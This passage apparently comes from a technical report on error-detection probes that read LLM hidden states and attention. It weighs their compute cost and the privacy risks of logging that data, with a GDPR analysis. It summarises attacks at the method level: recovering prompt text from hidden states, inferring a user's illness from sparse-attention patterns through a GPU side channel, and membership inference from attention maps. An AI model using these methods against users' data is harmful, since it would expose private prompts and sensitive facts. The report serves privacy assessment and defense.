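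The slowdown also depends on where the captured data goes. *vLLM-Lens*, a plug-in that captures hidden states but not attention, copies the data to main memory and compresses it. Saving one layer's values for every token made a 30-billion-parameter model about 20% slower. ORIGAMI runs a probe on the graphics processor and sends out only a score. Its nine test applications reduced throughput by an average of 1.8%, and a one-layer hidden-state probe was among those that reduced it least.

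Hidden-state probes perform as well as Head Entropy on familiar kinds of question, so the extra work of capturing attention is hard to justify there. It might be worthwhile on unfamiliar kinds, but Ostmeier and colleagues give conflicting figures. In their main text, a hidden-state probe applied to a new collection has an AUROC of 0.739, the same level as Head Entropy. In the appendix, its AUROC is 0.62 and Head Entropy's is 0.74.

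Checking whether several sampled answers agree takes far more computation than either. For ten answers, the model must write ten times as much text, although it can process the prompt once and write the answers in parallel. Wei and colleagues' slowest probe added 113%, much less than the 900% that nine extra answers would add. A separate judge is also expensive. Ghasemabadi and Niu spent about $500 to have Gemini 2.5 Pro assess the answers in their three sets of tests.

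Sampling and outside judges have the practical advantage of needing only the model's text. A customer who uses a model over the internet usually can't see its hidden states or attention weights, so only the company running the model can choose the methods that use them, which take less compute.

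## What stored attention data reveals about prompts and training data

A company that checks answers for errors may want to keep the attention data, for instance to train a better probe later. An attention map contains no words, but the model computes the attention weights from the words in the prompt, so different prompts usually produce different maps. Someone who has learned how the maps vary with the text may be able to infer the text from the maps. A log would probably also store an account number and a time with the data, which would connect it to a person.

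Stored attention data could expose a user's text, a sensitive fact about the user (such as an illness), or whether a particular text was in the model's training data. The last risk mostly affects the people who wrote the training text or appear in it. The evidence for the three risks varies a lot in quality.

### Recovering text from hidden states

The best evidence concerns hidden states, which many error detectors use alongside attention or instead of it. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) tried to recover the first 10 tokens of web pages from GPT-2 small, an old and very small model. They assumed access to the model's weights and to the last-layer hidden state of every token. They recovered 66.9% of 450 texts exactly, and 97.5% of 200 texts with a longer and wider search. An earlier method recovered all 100 texts on which they compared the two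 methods.

Most recovery errors were in common words, such as "the" and "of", and in punctuation. Names, technical terms and digits were nearly always correct, so even an imperfect recovery could expose the most sensitive parts of a text. The person recovering the text can also tell whether it worked, because feeding a wrong token back into the model produces a noticeably different hidden state.

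Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, had already recovered much longer texts from larger models. They tested six models on medical and coding prompts. With access to the weights of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they recovered a 4,112-token medical prompt from its middle-layer hidden states, with an F1 score of 0.87 for matching tokens. Without the weights, they learned from hidden states for their own texts and reached 0.82 on prompts of about 1,000 tokens. One attacker they considered is an outside auditor who receives hidden states to check a model for factual errors. A company that hired an outside error-detection service would give it the same access.

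Removing names from the logged text doesn't remove them from the hidden states. Begum (2026), in *Mechanistic Auditing of Privacy Retention in LLM Summarization*, had two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters summarize news articles and replace a person's name with a placeholder. A linear probe could still identify the person from the hidden states at the point where the model wrote the placeholder.

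These results don't necessarily apply to attention. Słowikowski and Majewski rely on a proof that, under certain conditions, two different texts never produce the same last-layer hidden states in a model like GPT-2. They cite no such proof for attention maps. Someone with the model and a full set of maps could probably still confirm a guess about the text by running the guessed text through the model and comparing the maps. This conclusion rests on reasoning, as no published experiment appears to have tried to recover text from stored maps.

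### Inferring an illness from sparse attention

*SparLeak* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that attention itself can reveal sensitive facts. It studies sparse attention, in which each token attends only to a selected few of the earlier tokens. The selection determines which parts of the GPU's memory the model reads, and another program on the same GPU can detect traces of these reads. The attacker runs such a program without special privileges. The service puts a fixed, public prompt around each private question, and the attacker trains a classifier on questions with known answers.

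The tests covered LongChat-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, each with three kinds of sparse attention, on questions about health, finance and law. The attack used the memory traces to infer facts about the question and was right 90.9% of the time on average. It also correctly identified 87.3% of the tokens in the model's response.

This attacker never sees a stored record, but Chen and colleagues also gave their classifier the exact patterns of selected tokens, which resemble what a log of sparse attention would contain. The classifier picked the right illness out of 60 in 83% to nearly 100% of cases, depending on the model and the kind of sparse attention. A random guess would be right 1.7% of the time.

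The patterns also differed between response tokens, even between "health" and "healthy". The 87.3% overstates how well the attack would work on arbitrary text, because the classifier chose from a limited list of tokens collected from similar responses. The health questions came from templates filled in with details such as an illness and an age. Real questions vary more in wording, and a patient might mention two illnesses, so the classifier would probably make more mistakes on them.

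### Inferring what was in the training data

Membership inference tries to determine whether a text was in a model's training data. Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues (2026), in *AttenMIA*, did this with attention maps, assuming full access to the model's internals. They reduced the maps to a few numbers per head, such as how closely a head's map resembles the corresponding one in the next layer, and how much the map changes when some words are removed or replaced. They then trained a classifier on these numbers, using texts already known to be in or out of the training data. The models they tested had 1.4 billion to 66 billion parameters.

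On WikiMIA, a collection of Wikipedia excerpts, AttenMIA had an average AUROC of 0.99 for excerpts of 32 tokens. But the training texts in WikiMIA date from before 2017 and the others from 2023 or later, so the two groups are easy to tell apart without the language model. *SoK* (2024) trained a classifier on word counts alone and also got 0.99, mostly from the years mentioned in the text. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) independently found the same problem. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, its word-count classifier found 94.7% of the training texts, compared with 43.2% for the best attack published at the time.

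AttenMIA's other collection, MIMIR, draws its training and non-training texts from the same sources. To ensure the non-training texts are new to the model, its makers removed those that overlap too much with the training data. They used a mild filter for one version of the collection and a strict filter for another. The texts that pass the strict filter are unusual, so a word-count classifier can again recognize them. Zaree and colleagues don't say which version they used. The table compares their AUROC for Pythia-6.9B with the word-count results in *SoK*.

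| Source of the texts | Word counts, mild filter | Word counts, strict filter | AttenMIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 0.68 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| PubMed | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| arXiv | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| Wikipedia | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Web pages | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.71 |

AttenMIA does best on the sources where the strict filter makes word counts most informative, and the two rank all the sources in the same order. Zaree and colleagues probably used the strict version, because a plain perplexity score reached 0.86 on mathematics problems in their tests, while *SoK* found that such scores were no better than chance on the mild version. Much of AttenMIA's success may therefore come from differences between the texts. It beats word counts on every source, but attention features could simply be better at detecting the same differences.

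AttenMIA worked just as well on models whose makers had removed duplicates from the training data to reduce memorization. Zaree and colleagues conclude that removing duplicates gives little protection, but a classifier that detects differences between the texts would show the same result. The paper's inconsistent predictions add to the doubt, since it predicts in one place that rewording changes attention more for training texts than for others, and in another that it changes attention less.

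Attacks that use only a model's outputs do much worse on carefully matched texts. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared texts that a model had already seen in training with texts scheduled for later in the same run, and six attacks had AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.51. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) matched texts by quality, date and wording where possible, and the best of 18 attacks averaged 0.68. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) used an attack that needs much more compute because it involves training many comparison models, and its AUROC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings.

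None of these three studies tested attention, so it might still reveal more than outputs do. A simple control would be to compute AttenMIA's features with a model trained on none of the texts. If the AUROC stayed high, the features would be detecting something other than membership.

Logging also adds little to this risk when a model's weights are public, because anyone can run the model and compute the features. For a closed model, a leaked log would give outsiders features they couldn't otherwise compute, but only for texts that someone had submitted.

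### What compression removes

A company could store full attention maps, a list of the weights above a threshold with their token positions, a pooled grid like the one in Gnosis, or one number per head. Suppose a clinic puts a fixed text before every patient's question, with "diabetes" at token 57 and "asthma" at token 91. One head gives 0.7 of its attention weight to whichever illness the question is about.

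The full map shows which illness it is, and so does the list, since 0.7 is far above any likely threshold. Whether a 256 by 256 grid shows it depends on the length of the text. In a text of 12,000 tokens, each cell is about 47 tokens wide, so both illnesses fall into the second column and the grid can't separate them. In a text of up to 256 tokens, the grid can store every weight separately, so no detail is lost. The head's entropy is the same for both illnesses if the rest of its weight is spread in the same way. But other heads may spread their attention differently for the two questions, so hundreds of entropies together might still reveal the illness.

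| Stored record | What it keeps | What it loses | Closest published test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full maps | Every weight and position | None of the weights | None on stored maps |
| Weights above a threshold | Strong links and their positions | Weak links | Exact sparse patterns: right illness 83% to nearly 100% of the time |
| Pooled grid | Approximate positions | Exact positions in long texts | Sparse patterns pooled over 20 tokens: health facts right 57% of the time, more after further processing |
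| One number per head | How concentrated or stable attention is | Positions, in most cases | AttenMIA, on texts that differ in other ways |

No published study appears to have directly measured what any of these stored records reveals about a user's prompt. The sparse-attention tests come closest, but they used a fixed prompt and a different kind of attention.

Chen and colleagues grouped the exact attention patterns into blocks of 5 to 20 tokens, and larger blocks made the attack less accurate. They then estimated the pattern within each block from the pooled values and general knowledge of how attention clusters, and accuracy recovered substantially. This estimate can't restore anything about a particular question that pooling had destroyed, so the pooled data must still have contained the information in a form the first classifier couldn't use. If one method fails to infer an illness from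 pooled data, a better method may still succeed.

The full maps reveal at least as much as the other three records, because anyone with the maps can compute the others. A grid and a set of entropies can't be ranked this way, because each may preserve details that the other loses.

A direct test would use the same classifier to identify an illness from each kind of record, using the same prompts. The prompts should be real questions of similar length, because attention statistics vary with length and the classifier could use that to tell the prompts apart.

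### Why a small record can still leak

Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so storing one 2-byte entropy per head takes 16,384 bits. Seventeen bits can specify any token in the model's vocabulary, so the record has room for about 960 tokens, more than most questions contain. The entropies may not encode the question, but their small size doesn't rule it out. Even a single bit could reveal something sensitive, such as whether someone asked about HIV.

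Differential privacy offers a formal guarantee. It limits how much any one input can change the probability of what gets stored. For a log of prompts, the condition is

P(record is in S, given text x) ≤ exp(ε) × P(record is in S, given text x′)

for every pair of texts x and x′ and every set S of possible records. The number ε sets the strength of the protection. With ε = 0.1, a record that has a 10% chance of appearing for one text has at most an 11.1% chance for any other, so seeing it reveals little. With ε = 5, the two probabilities can differ by a factor of 148.

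An ordinary attention summary can't meet this condition at any ε. The same text always gives the same entropies, apart from small rounding differences, so a particular record has a probability of 1 for one text and 0 for another. The company would have to add random noise. For texts of up to 400 tokens, each entropy lies between 0 and 6, so switching to another text could in principle change all 1,024 entropies by 6, a total of about 6,100. The standard method, the Laplace mechanism, adds noise with an average size equal to this total divided by ε. At ε = 1, each entropy would get noise averaging about 6,100 in size, which would make it useless for judging the answer.

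Averages over many answers are easier to protect. If the company stores only each head's average entropy over 100,000 answers, one answer can change the averages by a total of about 0.06, so adding noise of that size is enough to protect it. The company could use the noisy averages to check whether a model's attention has drifted since last month, but not whether a particular answer is wrong. The noise also protects a single answer better than it protects a user who contributed fifty.

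Weaker forms of noise have had mixed results. Dong and colleagues tested four defenses for hidden states, including noise based on differential privacy, and found that they couldn't stop the attack that works without the weights without badly damaging the model's output. Chen and colleagues replaced 30% of the tokens that sparse attention had selected with random ones. For Llama-3-8B, the attack's average success fell from 90% to 73%, while response quality, measured by word overlap, fell from 0.48 to 0.16. Noise in a stored copy wouldn't affect the model's responses, so a company could add more of it, up to the point where its error detector stops working.

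A privacy guarantee for training data has to come from the training process, which must limit and obscure each document's influence on the model. Adding noise to the logs can't provide this guarantee, because anyone with direct access to the model can bypass them.

### Data minimisation

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data in Article 4 as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. An attention record stored under a user's account fits this definition even though it contains no words. Article 5(1)(c), the data minimisation principle, requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of the processing.

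How much attention data a company needs to store depends on its purpose. To flag doubtful answers as the model writes them, it can compute the entropies in memory, run the probe and store only the score, so storing full maps would be hard to justify. To investigate complaints later, it might need the probe's inputs, but some probes use only a small share of the available numbers. Developing a new kind of probe may require full maps, though probably only for a limited sample of answers. Under Article 5(1)(e), the company may keep data in a form that identifies people only as long as the purpose requires.

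Storing summaries instead of attention maps helps a company comply with the data minimisation rule, but the summaries remain personal data as long as someone can connect them to a user, so the rules on security, access and deletion still apply. If a user has the right to have a conversation erased, deleting the text while keeping its hidden states could leave most of the conversation recoverable.
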